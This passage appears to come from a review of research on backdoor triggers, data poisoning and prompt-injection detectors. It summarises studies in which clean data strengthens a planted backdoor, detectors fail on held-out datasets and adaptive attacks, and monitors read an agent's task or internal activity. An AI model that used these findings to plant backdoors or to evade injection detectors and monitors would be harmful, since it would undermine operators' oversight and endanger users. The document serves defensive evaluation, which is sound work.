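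Bugs were also fragile. When Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured pictures that exploited them, the model returned to the correct answer about 86% of the time, whereas ordinary adversarial pictures kept the attacker's label 95% of the time.

A detector could therefore recognise some bugs without knowing anything about the attacker, by checking whether other models give the same answer or whether a harmless transformation restores the original answer. Neither check would work as well on an adversarial example that uses real patterns. Comparing models might also expose a backdoor if the other models were trained on different data, but their answers would also differ on inputs with ordinary features that were common in only one of the datasets.

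### The hashtag on a film review

The same question arises for text. Lin and colleagues added the tag "#Disappointed" to favourable film reviews, such as one praising a film's jokes and slapstick. In their test, the tag counts as an adversarial attack whenever it changes the model's classification to negative.

An adversarial example is supposed to leave the right answer unchanged, as when people still see a dog in an altered picture of one. The tag, however, can reasonably change how people interpret a review. It is a useful feature in Ilyas and colleagues' sense, and people can read it.

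The best way to interpret the tag depends on who tends to add it. Suppose a review is 90% likely to be positive, judging by its words without the tag, and that honest reviewers put "#Disappointed" on 2% of negative reviews and 0.1% of positive ones. The tag is then 20 times as common on negative reviews, so it lowers the odds that the review is positive from 9 to 1 to 9 to 20, or 31%, and a sensible reader would switch to "negative". Now suppose attackers also add the tag to 5% of positive reviews. It then appears on about 5.1% of positive reviews and still 2% of negative ones, so the same review with the tag is 96% likely to be positive.

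Lin and colleagues added negative tags only to positive reviews, so in their test the tag was a sign of a positive review. A model could not know that from a single prompt. They also kept only the reviews on which the tag changed the verdict, and these probably include many lukewarm ones. UniGuardian's moderate scores on these tests are therefore hard to interpret, since it may have been right to pass some of the tagged reviews.

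Lin and colleagues define an attack partly by the attacker's intent. By that definition, the same review is benign if a disappointed reviewer wrote the tag and poisoned if somebody else added it to mislead the model. A better test of adversarial attacks would have people judge the reviews again with the tags in place and keep only those they still considered positive. Wallace and colleagues avoided most of this difficulty in their work on universal triggers by barring words that express sentiment.

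### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

Whether a cue becomes a trigger can depend on examples the attacker did not tamper with. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that some poisoned data had little or no effect alone but created a backdoor when combined with clean data.

In their main experiment, they told a model with 8 billion parameters to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 of its answers, which contained only numbers. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. They then added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users. A new copy fine-tuned on the combined lists answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

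Longer training doesn't explain this, because the same number of training steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German. Training on 20 times as many poisoned lists, still without clean ones, produced at most 4% German. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the examples, the effect disappeared in all nine versions they tried.

They found the same pattern in other settings:

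| Poisoned examples | Unwanted behaviour when the trigger is present | Poisoned data alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists for Michael | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Obsolete bird names for Michael | Writes like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Cheating on tasks, under a system prompt that asks for it | Gives misaligned answers to unrelated questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
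| Handwritten digits 0 to 4 with a white patch, labelled 7 | Reads a patched 5, 6, 8 or 9 as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the name Michael and the number task always occur together, so the data doesn't determine which of them goes with German. Training tends to link German to the task, which is the larger feature, and this link has no effect on ordinary questions because they don't involve number lists. In the clean lists, the task occurs without the hidden influence of German, which leaves the name as the explanation.

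With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the model predicts that the share of the behaviour that carries over to ordinary questions with the trigger will be

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Here q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With these values and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 3% without clean data and rises to 76% with 100,000 closely matched clean examples. If the clean data are unrelated to the poisoned task, q is 0 and L stays at 3%.

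The experiments mostly agree with the regression model. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions reduced the German answers to zero. In the cheating experiment, though, general instructions still raised the rate of misaligned answers to 9.7%. The regression model also can't explain why a smaller language model learned to answer in German from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean ones.

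Khaddaj and colleagues' measure of strength depends on context in the same way, because g(k) is an average over models that also train on the rest of the data. An auditor who tests a suspicious batch by training a model on it alone could measure almost no effect from examples that would create a backdoor in a model trained on the full dataset. This may not always happen, since adding clean data made little difference to the backdoors in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Clarke and colleagues used small models and data they constructed, and they fine-tuned the language models instead of training them from scratch.

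### What would settle the question

One way to settle the question is to find a property that triggers have and ordinary features lack, and that a defender can check without knowing anything about the attacker. The other is to prove that no such property exists.

If a trigger is by definition a cue that somebody planted, testing can't always distinguish it from an ordinary feature. Suppose a photographer who likes cats in hats happens to produce exactly the training set an attacker would. Any test of the data, or of a model trained on them, gives the same result in both cases. So, as with Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's refund requests, the probabilities of missing the attack and of accusing the photographer add up to 1.

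But such coincidences may be rare. A clean dataset is unlikely to teach a model to refuse every question that contains "cf", for example. Khaddaj and colleagues show only that a trigger can look natural. It would be more useful to know how much effectiveness an attacker has to give up to make a trigger look ordinary.

We could also define a trigger by its effect, as a cue that changes the answer for a reason people would reject. The hat and the grass behind the cow would both count, whoever was responsible. Reese and colleagues report that some methods developed to find planted backdoors also help find and fix accidental flaws. This definition doesn't require the attacker's history, but somebody has to decide which reasons are acceptable for each task, and people could disagree about "#Disappointed".

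Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a more limited result in the defender's favour, for attackers who plant a rule for recognising triggers only through the labels of poisoned training examples. Training a model to follow such a rule means learning the rule from examples, so a defender who has the full model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training procedure and recover the rule about as accurately. A rule that is too hard to learn can't be planted this way. The cryptographic backdoors avoid this limit because their makers insert them through the weights or the random numbers used in training.

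The proof assumes that the defender already has inputs correctly labelled as triggers or non-triggers. These might come from deliberate testing or from investigating an attack, and Kaneko does not claim that access to the model is enough to find them. The result therefore helps a defender who has found some triggers to recognise others that follow the same rule, but does not help anyone find the first one.

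## Whether detector scores hold outside the test set

A prompt detector can do well on a test for the wrong reason, as Khaddaj and colleagues' image classifier learned to associate hats with cats. If the attacks in its training data came mostly from a hacking contest and the benign prompts mostly from office email, the detector may have learned to recognise office email. A test set drawn from the same two sources wouldn't reveal this, because the shortcut works there too.

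Supporters of text detectors expect them to learn what attacks have in common, while critics suspect that they learn only what the attacks in their training data looked like. The two sides therefore disagree about how well detectors work on prompts from other sources, which several researchers tested in 2026.

### Leaving out whole datasets

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, gathered about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, 47% of them malicious, and trained probes to tell the malicious ones from the rest. In the usual kind of test, some of every dataset goes into training and the rest into testing. Fomin compared this with a stricter test, which trains the probe on all the datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset in turn. The AUROC fell for every model whose internal activity the probes read:

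| Model | Usual test | Whole datasets left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen 3.5, 4 billion | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5, 2 billion | 0.998 | 0.829 |

These scores are still far above 0.5, so the probes learned something that carries over to new data. But the usual test gave no way to predict how much would carry over to a particular dataset. With Llama, accuracy fell by 1 percentage point on one dataset and 25 on another. On a collection of attacks against AI agents, the probe caught 98.9% with Llama and none with the smallest Qwen model.

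Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only benign prompts, so a probe can classify their prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset. The datasets are easy to recognise, since a separate classifier trained to identify which one a prompt came from was right 96.6% of the time. But this can't fully explain the gap, which was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt.

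To look for shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each of which ideally represents one concept. A classifier gives each feature a weight. If wⱼ is the weight of feature j after training on everything, and wⱼ(−i) is its weight when dataset i is left out, the feature's retention is

rⱼ = min over i of wⱼ(−i) / wⱼ.

A feature whose weight falls from 2.0 to 0.3 when one dataset is left out has a retention of 0.15, so most of its apparent value depends on that dataset. Fomin counted features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. They made up 28% of the 50 features with the largest weights on Llama and 44% on Gemma. The Llama figure depends heavily on the cutoff, ranging from 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 to 56% with a cutoff of 0.7.

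Fomin doesn't blame the shortcuts for the drop in performance. Removing the 14 shortcut features on Llama changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points on a 100-point scale, apparently because other features carry the same information. Seven standard methods for making classifiers generalise better didn't eliminate the drop either.

Fomin also ran ready-made detectors on the same prompts. Of the indirect injections, which hide instructions in emails and other outside text, Prompt Guard 2 caught 37%, Llama Guard (Meta's filter for harmful content) 27%, and Llama 3.1 acting as a judge 7%. The workshop abstract of *When Benchmarks Lie* summarises this as 7% to 37% detection of indirect attacks on agents, but the figures don't include attacks through an agent's tools. In that separate category, the judge caught 21.5%, and the two filters couldn't run because they don't accept tool descriptions.

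The judge's 7% is especially sensitive to how its instructions are worded. When Fomin tried four wordings on a smaller set of prompts, the judge's detection rate ranged from 11% to 93%, and its false positive rate from 1.4% to 18.9%. A single figure for "a language model as judge" therefore mostly reflects the particular instructions used.

### Position, trigger words and topic

If a detector relies on a superficial cue, adding that cue to a harmless prompt should cause a false alarm. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested three possible cues, using only benign prompts. Two of the tests examine models trained with StruQ or SecAlign to resist injections. Only the third, which tests trigger words, includes separate filters.

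For the test of position, they put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt. The refusal rates on general-knowledge questions were:

| Model | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

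Injected instructions often come late in the training examples for these defences, so the models seem to have learned to treat anything that comes late as suspect. That would be a serious fault in an application where users ask several things at once.

The test of trigger words used 113 benign prompts containing words that are common in attacks. Li and colleagues compared the share that five filters flagged with the share they flagged among about 4,000 ordinary benign prompts. They then removed the trigger words from the 113 prompts and ran the filters again:

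| Filter | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with trigger words | Same prompts, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The abstract says that inserting a single trigger word raises false refusals by up to 50%. That figure comes from comparing the first two columns, which contain different prompts. The last two columns are a fairer comparison because only the trigger words change. Removing those words cut ProtectAI v2's false alarms by 30 points, so they do affect that filter. Lakera Guard's false alarms fell by only 11 points, so something else about the prompts must account for most of its difference between the first two columns.

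The evidence that unfamiliar topics matter is weaker. Li and colleagues report that average accuracy on three sets of exam questions fell by 9 to 19 points after defence training, and attribute this to topics missing from the training data. But three of their four averages equal those from the two-question test, so they include every case where a model refused to answer the second question. When a general-knowledge question came first, Llama's accuracy fell from 68% to 60% with StruQ and 55% with SecAlign, and Mistral's fell from 46% to about 30% with either defence. Defence training made the models less accurate, but without a comparison on familiar topics we can't tell whether the topic was responsible.

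### An instruction alone and inside a document

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested three detectors as a company might use them. For each one, Biswas chose the threshold that flagged 1% of benign prompts in a standard collection of direct injections, then kept that threshold for every other kind of prompt. The detectors missed this share of attacks:

| Detector | Direct injections | Harmful instructions in documents | Harmless-looking instructions in documents | Jailbreaks |
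|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 55% | 65% | 69% | 14% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 53% | 22% | 69% | 1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 84% | 90% | 97% | 8% |

The harmful instructions told the model to insert scams or misinformation. The harmless-looking ones told it to change the form of its answer, such as by replying in another language. All three detectors were good at catching jailbreaks but poor at catching harmless-looking instructions in documents.

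False alarms were also more common on documents than on short prompts. At the threshold that flagged 1% of benign prompts in the original collection, ProtectAI v2 flagged 40% of benign documents, the larger Prompt Guard 2 flagged 15% and the smaller one flagged 3%.

To find out why the detectors missed so much, Biswas presented the same instructions alone and inside documents and compared the average scores, which run from 0 (benign) to 1 (attack):

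| Detector | Instruction | Alone | In a document |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | Harmless-looking | 0.523 | 0.070 |
| ProtectAI v2 | Harmful | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | Harmless-looking | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | Harmful | 0.105 | 0.072 |

An instruction becomes an indirect injection when it is placed inside somebody else's document, so a detector that reliably detects injections should score it higher there. ProtectAI v2 scored it lower. The larger Prompt Guard 2's scores barely changed when the instruction was placed in a document, and depended mainly on how harmful the instruction was.

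Placing instructions in a document also makes the prompt longer, and length alone could have lowered the scores. Biswas checked this by surrounding the harmless-looking instructions with up to 600 characters of either ordinary document text or neutral padding. With no added text, the scores were the same. With 600 characters, ProtectAI v2 gave the instructions an average score of 0.007 in document text and 0.600 in padding. The two versions were equally long, so length can't explain the difference. But padding is itself unusual and may have raised the score, so the control doesn't fully isolate the effect of a sensible document.

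Prompt Guard 2 scores low partly because Meta defines an attack narrowly, as an attempt to override instructions, and a request to reply in another language doesn't necessarily try to override anything.

Biswas's headline finding concerns confidence. If p is the score a detector gives to an attack, the severity of its misses is the average of 1 − p over the attacks it missed. This was at least 0.99 in every test with enough misses to measure, which Biswas takes as evidence that the detectors are nearly certain when they are wrong. But a missed attack is by definition one that scored below the threshold t, so

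severity > 1 − t.

The three thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028, so severity would have been at least 0.972 whatever the detectors had learned. The low thresholds do show that these scores shouldn't be read as probabilities, because all three detectors would have flagged a prompt that scored only 0.03.

If a detector is calibrated, about 10% of the prompts it scores at 0.1 are attacks. On harmful instructions in documents, the larger Prompt Guard 2 had an overall calibration error of 0.062. A detector that scored every text at 0 would have had an error of 0.072, because only 60 of the 838 texts were attacks. On the attacks alone, Prompt Guard 2's scores were on average 0.907 below the ideal of 1. This gap measures missed attacks more than bad calibration, since even a calibrated detector would give low scores to attacks it couldn't distinguish from benign text. But it does show why an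 operator shouldn't rely on the overall error.

A detector can also rank attacks above benign documents but miss most of them because its threshold is too high. Biswas used Qwen2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, as a judge, and it ranked harmless-looking instructions in documents well above benign documents, with an AUROC of 0.909. At the threshold set on direct injections, it missed 80.5% of these instructions. It flagged only 0.1% of benign documents at that threshold, so a lower one would have caught more attacks while keeping false alarms within the intended 1%.

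### Average accuracy and worst-case security

All of these tests use attacks that weren't designed to beat the detector being tested. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, including detectors, with attacks adapted to each one. These attacks defeated most of the defences, usually more than 90% of the time.

This doesn't contradict the good results that detectors achieve on test sets, because the two kinds of test measure different quantities. Let miss(x) be 1 if a detector passes an attack x and 0 if it catches it. A test set drawn from a collection D estimates the average,

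E[ miss(x) ], for x drawn from D.

Someone who needs a guarantee cares about the worst case,

max miss(x), over every working attack x that the attacker could send.

A detector that misses one attack in a thousand has an average miss rate of 0.001, but its miss rate on that one attack is 1. The average is the right measure for most uses of machine learning, such as spell checking, because users don't look for inputs that cause mistakes. But attackers look for a detector's mistakes, and once they find an attack that works, they can send it repeatedly. The test set then no longer resembles the attacks the detector receives.

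The number of attempts matters even if the attacker learns nothing from failure. Suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past the detector, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. If the operator closes an account after three flagged prompts, the same attacker has about a 3% chance per account. So a detector's value depends a lot on what happens after it raises an alarm. Closing accounts helps less when the attacker can cheaply open new ones, and it doesn't help at all if the attacker works out an attack somewhere the operator can't see.

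Leaving whole datasets out of training gives a more realistic estimate of a detector's performance, but only of its average performance. Fomin says that a detector could pass this test and still be vulnerable to an attacker who adapts.

Detectors can still be worth using. Nasr and colleagues concede that they provide practical value by "blocking some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks". In Biswas's tests on two small models without other defences, about two in five of the instructions hidden in documents worked. ProtectAI v2 and the larger Prompt Guard 2 caught between 32% and 47% of those that worked. That is a real reduction in harm, but the thresholds used also flagged many benign documents. The attacks the detectors missed worked about as often as the ones they caught, so the detectors were no better at catching attacks that worked than attacks that failed.

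### What retraining gains and costs

Three studies from late 2026 tested how well developers can counter a new attack by adding examples of it to the training data.

In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) built a set of 5,441 artificial prompts in which an instruction's position reveals almost nothing about whether it is malicious. A detector trained on part of this set scored 100% on test prompts from the same pool as its training prompts, but 75.5% when the test set included three types of attack missing from the training data. Neither a larger model nor more training data of the types already covered helped.

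Adding 24 examples of the two main missing types raised accuracy from 66.7% to 96.5% on the remaining attacks of those types and a set of benign prompts. The detector also caught every attack built from templates it hadn't seen, so the improvement didn't come from memorising exact wording.

When Akhi put harmless instructions in the same unusual forms, the extra examples turned out to have made the detector flag more of them. One of the missing types disguises an instruction by encoding it. With the 24 extra examples, the detector caught 96% of malicious encoded prompts, up from 23%, but the share of harmless encoded prompts it let through fell from 92% to 9%. It had learned to treat encoded text as suspicious because all 24 examples were attacks and the training data had no harmless encoded prompts.

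The obvious remedy is to add harmless examples that resemble attacks. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, added 419 of these to the training data of two detectors. Here are the false positive rates before and after for DeBERTa, the more accurate of the two:

| Benign prompts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the researchers to resemble attacks | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| From public collections, on security and related topics | 31.4% | 31.0% |

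The detector learned to pass the kind of benign prompt the researchers wrote, but its handling of benign prompts written by other people barely changed. Using a smaller or larger share of the 419 examples made no consistent difference. Adjusting the threshold couldn't solve the problem either, because about a third of all these benign prompts had originally scored above 0.9, well within the range of attack scores.

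The prompts from public collections were deliberately difficult, so 31% isn't an estimate of false alarms in ordinary use. DeBERTa's false alarm rate on ordinary benign prompts was 1.2% before the extra training. Shire and Kim didn't try adding examples from the public collections, which might have worked.

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, got better results with closely matched examples. They studied probes that monitor AI agents in four simulated applications, including banking and travel booking. According to their paper, Anthropic runs probes for prompt injection across many of its products.

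In the usual test, a probe must distinguish moments when an agent has just read an injection from other moments in the same conversations. Kale and Vishwanath built a classifier that used only seven numbers, such as how many messages came before and how long the latest text was. It had an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.98 without using the words or the model's internal activity. A high score on this test is therefore no evidence that a probe can recognise an injection.

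They then gave each attack two harmless partners. One was the same moment in the same task with no injection. The other had a harmless notice in place of the attacker's request, with the same formatting. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's paired emails worked similarly, but here the researchers also used such partners for training. The table gives the median results over six models:

| Probe | Application | No injection, flagged | Harmless notice, flagged | Successful attacks caught |
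|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual training | Seen in training | 80% | 98% | 79% |
| With matched examples | Seen in training | 17% | 11% | 95% |
| Usual training | New | 70% | 94% | 80% |
| With matched examples | New | 6% | 10% | 82% |

The false alarm figures use the default threshold. The detection rates use a stricter threshold, which flags 1% of normal text in the training applications, and they cover only attacks that fooled the agent. Most of the improvement from 79% to 95% came from a better type of classifier, which reached 91% without the matched examples. The matched examples mainly reduced false alarms, and this reduction carried over to new applications.

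In new applications, the retrained probes caught only 58% of attacks without special formatting at the default threshold, while the usual probes caught 95%. Kale and Vishwanath also put harmless notices in two other formats that had appeared only in attacks during training, and the retrained probes flagged 49% of them even in familiar applications. The probes had learned that one format could be harmless, but this carried over only partly to the others.

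In all three studies, the detectors learned the distinctions that the added examples required, and only some of what they learned carried over to other prompts. Retraining therefore helps against a known type of attack if the developer also supplies harmless prompts of the same form. It offers much less assurance against new types, which developers can't add to the training data until someone notices them.

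### An evaluation that could decide the matter

Tests of whether detectors learn what an attack is could usually be much better. A convincing test would leave out whole datasets and whole types of attack, as Fomin and Akhi did, and set the threshold before anyone looked at the new prompts. It would pair each attack with harmless prompts that have the same length, position, format and vocabulary. It would also report the score of a simple classifier that uses only such superficial cues. If a detector kept nearly all of its accuracy under these conditions while the simple classifier did no better than chance, the critics would be wrong about that detector.

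The harmless prompts should include real ones from the intended application. Shire and Kim's results suggest that prompts written by the detector's developers are too easy once the detector has trained on similar ones. To test the claim that retraining keeps up with new attacks, an evaluator could freeze a detector each month, test it on attacks first used in the following month, then let the developer retrain it and repeat. This would measure how long new attacks work before the retrained detector catches them, which matters more to an operator than its accuracy on older attacks.

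Measuring worst-case security requires a separate test with attackers who know how the defence works and have time to adapt. The evaluator should report the share of attacks that both pass the detector and succeed against the model, for a stated number of attempts and amount of computing time. A curve would be better than a single percentage because it would distinguish a defence that attackers break after ten attempts from one they break after ten million. Nasr and colleagues point out that this test cannot prove a defence secure, since a stronger attacker might still break it. But it could measure how much harder a detector makes attacks, a benefit that supporters often claim and a fixed test set cannot show.

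## What information beyond the input adds

Retraining can improve a detector, but it can't supply facts that the detector never receives. The operator usually has other information, such as the user's request and a record of where each document came from. An operator who runs the model can also read its weights and internal activity.

### The user's task

An instruction to transfer money is routine if the user asked an agent to pay a bill, but suspicious if they asked for a summary. The user's request is normally part of the prompt, but detectors such as Prompt Guard 2 often receive only the fetched document.

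*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, April 2026) describes a monitor that checks an agent's next action against the user's task. It starts by finding the outside text that led to the action. To do this, it uses attention weights, the numbers inside a model that determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. If A(i) is the average attention that the action's tokens pay to token i of the outside text, the monitor scores every stretch of ten tokens:

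S(i) = (A(i) + A(i+1) + … + A(i+9)) / 10.

It keeps the three highest-scoring stretches that don't overlap, plus the 150 tokens before each and the 50 after, which cuts a long history to about 630 tokens. The surrounding text matters because models tend to concentrate a sentence's content in a few tokens, such as full stops, and give little attention to the other words.

A language model with 4 billion parameters then receives this extract, the user's task, the proposed action and a list of written rules. One rule defines an injection as text meant to take control away from the original task. Another exempts instructions that the agent needs for the task. The model gives its reasons before its verdict, so an operator can see which rule it applied.

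Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks with injections hidden in the data, and on long documents. These are some of the results:

| Detector | AgentDojo tasks completed without an attack | AgentDojo attacks that worked | Attacks in government reports that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 22% | 86% |
| Prompt Guard | 40% | 13% | 86% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 6–8% | 80% |
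| AgentWatcher | 71% | 0–1% | 6% |

Prompt Guard and PIGuard classify the text alone. AgentWatcher did much better, especially on long documents, but its search for influential text contributed little on AgentDojo. When the monitor received everything instead, at most 1% of attacks worked and the agent still completed 70% of its tasks. The search helped more on a code-completion test, where skipping it raised the success rate of simple attacks from 3% to 10%. Most of the improvement must therefore come from the monitor itself. But the monitor was always given the task, so its advantage might come from the written rules or the model's ability to reason about them, rather than from knowing the task.

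Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, did test a detector with and without the user's request. Their detector, CAD, judges one sentence at a time. It uses an encoder φ, which turns a text into 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning. Let q be the user's request, s the fetched text, sⱼ one sentence of it, and s₋ⱼ the text without that sentence. CAD represents the sentence by

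φ(sⱼ) and φ(q + s) − φ(q + s₋ⱼ).

The difference measures how much the sentence changes the meaning of the request and the document together. A small classifier scores each sentence from these numbers, and the software deletes any sentence that scores above 0.5. Unlike ONION, which also deletes parts of a text, CAD takes account of the user's request.

AgentDyn is a harder set of tasks than AgentDojo, and its agents often have to follow helpful instructions from outside. Liu and colleagues tried both fixed attacks and adaptive ones, in which a language model rewrote each injection over six rounds after seeing how the defended agent reacted. The results on AgentDyn were:

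| Detector | Tasks completed without an attack | Fixed attacks that worked | Adaptive attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 50.0% | 35.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 36.7% | 48.4% | 35.6% |
| PIGuard | 20.0% | 4.2% | 17.8% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0% | 7.1% | 13.2% |
| CAD | 36.7% | 3.5% | 8.6% |

The adaptive attacks worked less often than the fixed ones on the undefended agent, so they can't have been very strong. A more determined attacker would probably beat CAD more than 8.6% of the time.

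On AgentDyn, CAD without the user's request let through 7.9% of the fixed attacks and 7.5% of the adaptive ones, and the agent completed 28.3% of its tasks, compared with 36.7% with the full version. Without the rest of the document, CAD stopped more attacks than the full version, but the agent completed only 16.7% of its tasks. In this experiment, the extra information mainly helped CAD recognise harmless sentences. The request's contribution is uncertain, because the difference is only five of AgentDyn's 60 tasks. On AgentDojo, the three versions performed about equally well.

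Liu and colleagues also trained CAD on reworded attacks. At one setting, this reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks on AgentDojo from 8% to zero, but the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 58% to 42%. At the same setting, the agent completed only 3% of its tasks on AgentDyn. An operator would therefore have to tune the detector for each application.

CAD adds about 5% to an agent's running time on AgentDyn. AgentWatcher takes eight to ten seconds per check, so Wang and colleagues recommend using it only before risky actions, such as running shell commands.

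Even a detector that has the user's request may not be able to tell what the request permits. In one AgentDyn case, the user wants a pencil set, and an email from Alice asks for a replacement light bulb and gives her account details for the payment. AgentWatcher flagged the email, and the researchers count this as a false alarm. But neither the request nor the email establishes whether Alice may add to the shopping list.

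One of AgentWatcher's rules has the opposite problem. If the user asks the agent to read an email from Alice, the monitor should treat any instructions in that email as benign. But the user has only asked to read the email and hasn't agreed to do what Alice asks. The rule could therefore let through unauthorised requests like those in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's contract emails.

Both papers test only injections. Knowing the task might expose a backdoor trigger or a string of gibberish that looks out of place in a document, but not a trigger that fits the text. Neither method would remove a trigger that the user types, because both examine only text from outside sources.

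### The model's internal computation

An operator who runs the model can look for signs of an attack in its internal activity. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five ways of doing this in October 2026:

- PIShield reads the model's representation of the last token in the prompt. Its classifier learned from clean prompts and prompts with injections.
- J-Lens translates internal activity into words that the model is ready to use, and a classifier looks for words associated with attacks.
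- Attention Tracker measures how much the model's attention moves away from the user's instruction.
- A role probe measures how closely the outside text resembles a system message inside the model.
- An exposure probe reads the model's state just before it answers. It learned to recognise whether the model has just read an injection.

The researchers adapted all five to the same prompts, each of which contained a task and some outside text. They used 2,000 attacks and 1,000 benign prompts on each of two open models, Qwen 3.6 and Gemma 4. Another language model judged whether each answer had followed the attacker's instruction. On Qwen, 800 attacks succeeded, and on Gemma, 569 did. Gupta and Tembey then calculated separate AUROCs for successful and failed attacks, using the same benign prompts for both:

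| Method | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

PIShield and J-Lens were better at recognising failed attacks, and the other three were better at recognising successful ones. Gupta and Tembey suggest that an obvious injection produces a strong internal sign of its presence, which also makes it easier for the model to refuse. But to obey an injection, the model has to use it while forming an answer, and Attention Tracker comes closer to measuring that use.

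A single AUROC can hide this difference. On Qwen, PIShield and Attention Tracker scored almost the same on all attacks together (0.793 and 0.794) because 40% of the attacks had succeeded. If only 10% had succeeded, and each detector's separate scores on successful and failed attacks had stayed the same, PIShield would have scored 0.87 and Attention Tracker 0.72. If 90% had succeeded, PIShield would have scored 0.66 and Attention Tracker 0.92. A detector's ranking can therefore depend on how well the tested model resists attacks.

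The successful and failed attacks were different texts, so wording or length could explain some of the pattern. On Gemma, 234 of the 569 successful attacks had failed until the researchers strengthened them with the same kind of directive, and a method might have reacted to that directive. But only 53 of the 800 successful attacks on Qwen had this addition, and the five methods divided the same way there.

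Gupta and Tembey also cite BASIS, a 2026 study that compared successful attacks with failed ones. Its probe for the presence of an injection separated attacks from clean prompts perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, but scored only 0.707 at predicting which attacks would succeed. Probes trained to predict success averaged 0.953 across six models and four tasks. A detector therefore has to be trained on labels that match its purpose, whether that is detecting an injection or predicting its success.

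A model may recognise an attack and still not resist it. In another study that Gupta and Tembey describe, an exposure probe correctly flagged an injection 634 times. In 47% of those cases, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action.

A user may want an agent to follow an installation guide, so a strong influence from outside text doesn't prove an attack. The benign examples that Gupta and Tembey print contain ordinary records and documents without such instructions. Attention Tracker might give more false alarms on prompts that do contain them.

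Internal activity can also reveal backdoor triggers. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Using sparse autoencoders, as Fomin did to look for shortcuts, the researchers found features that distinguished prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly. These features didn't necessarily control the switch, but the researchers could suppress it by turning off certain others. However, they already knew the trigger, and a defender who doesn't know it has no triggered prompts to compare with normal ones.

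### Where the text came from

An operator can avoid deciding whether a document is malicious by limiting what any outside document can make the system do. The NCSC recommended this approach in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, its technical director for platforms research.

The article argues that comparing prompt injection with SQL injection is dangerous because it leads developers to expect a complete fix. It recommends treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that they can't repair a language model and should therefore limit what a fooled model can do.

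David C's article repeats a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges while it does so. A model reading email from strangers would then have no access to tools that the user wouldn't give to a stranger. The article also advises operators to log failed tool calls, since attackers usually need several attempts. If the remaining risk is too great, the task may be unsuitable for a language model.

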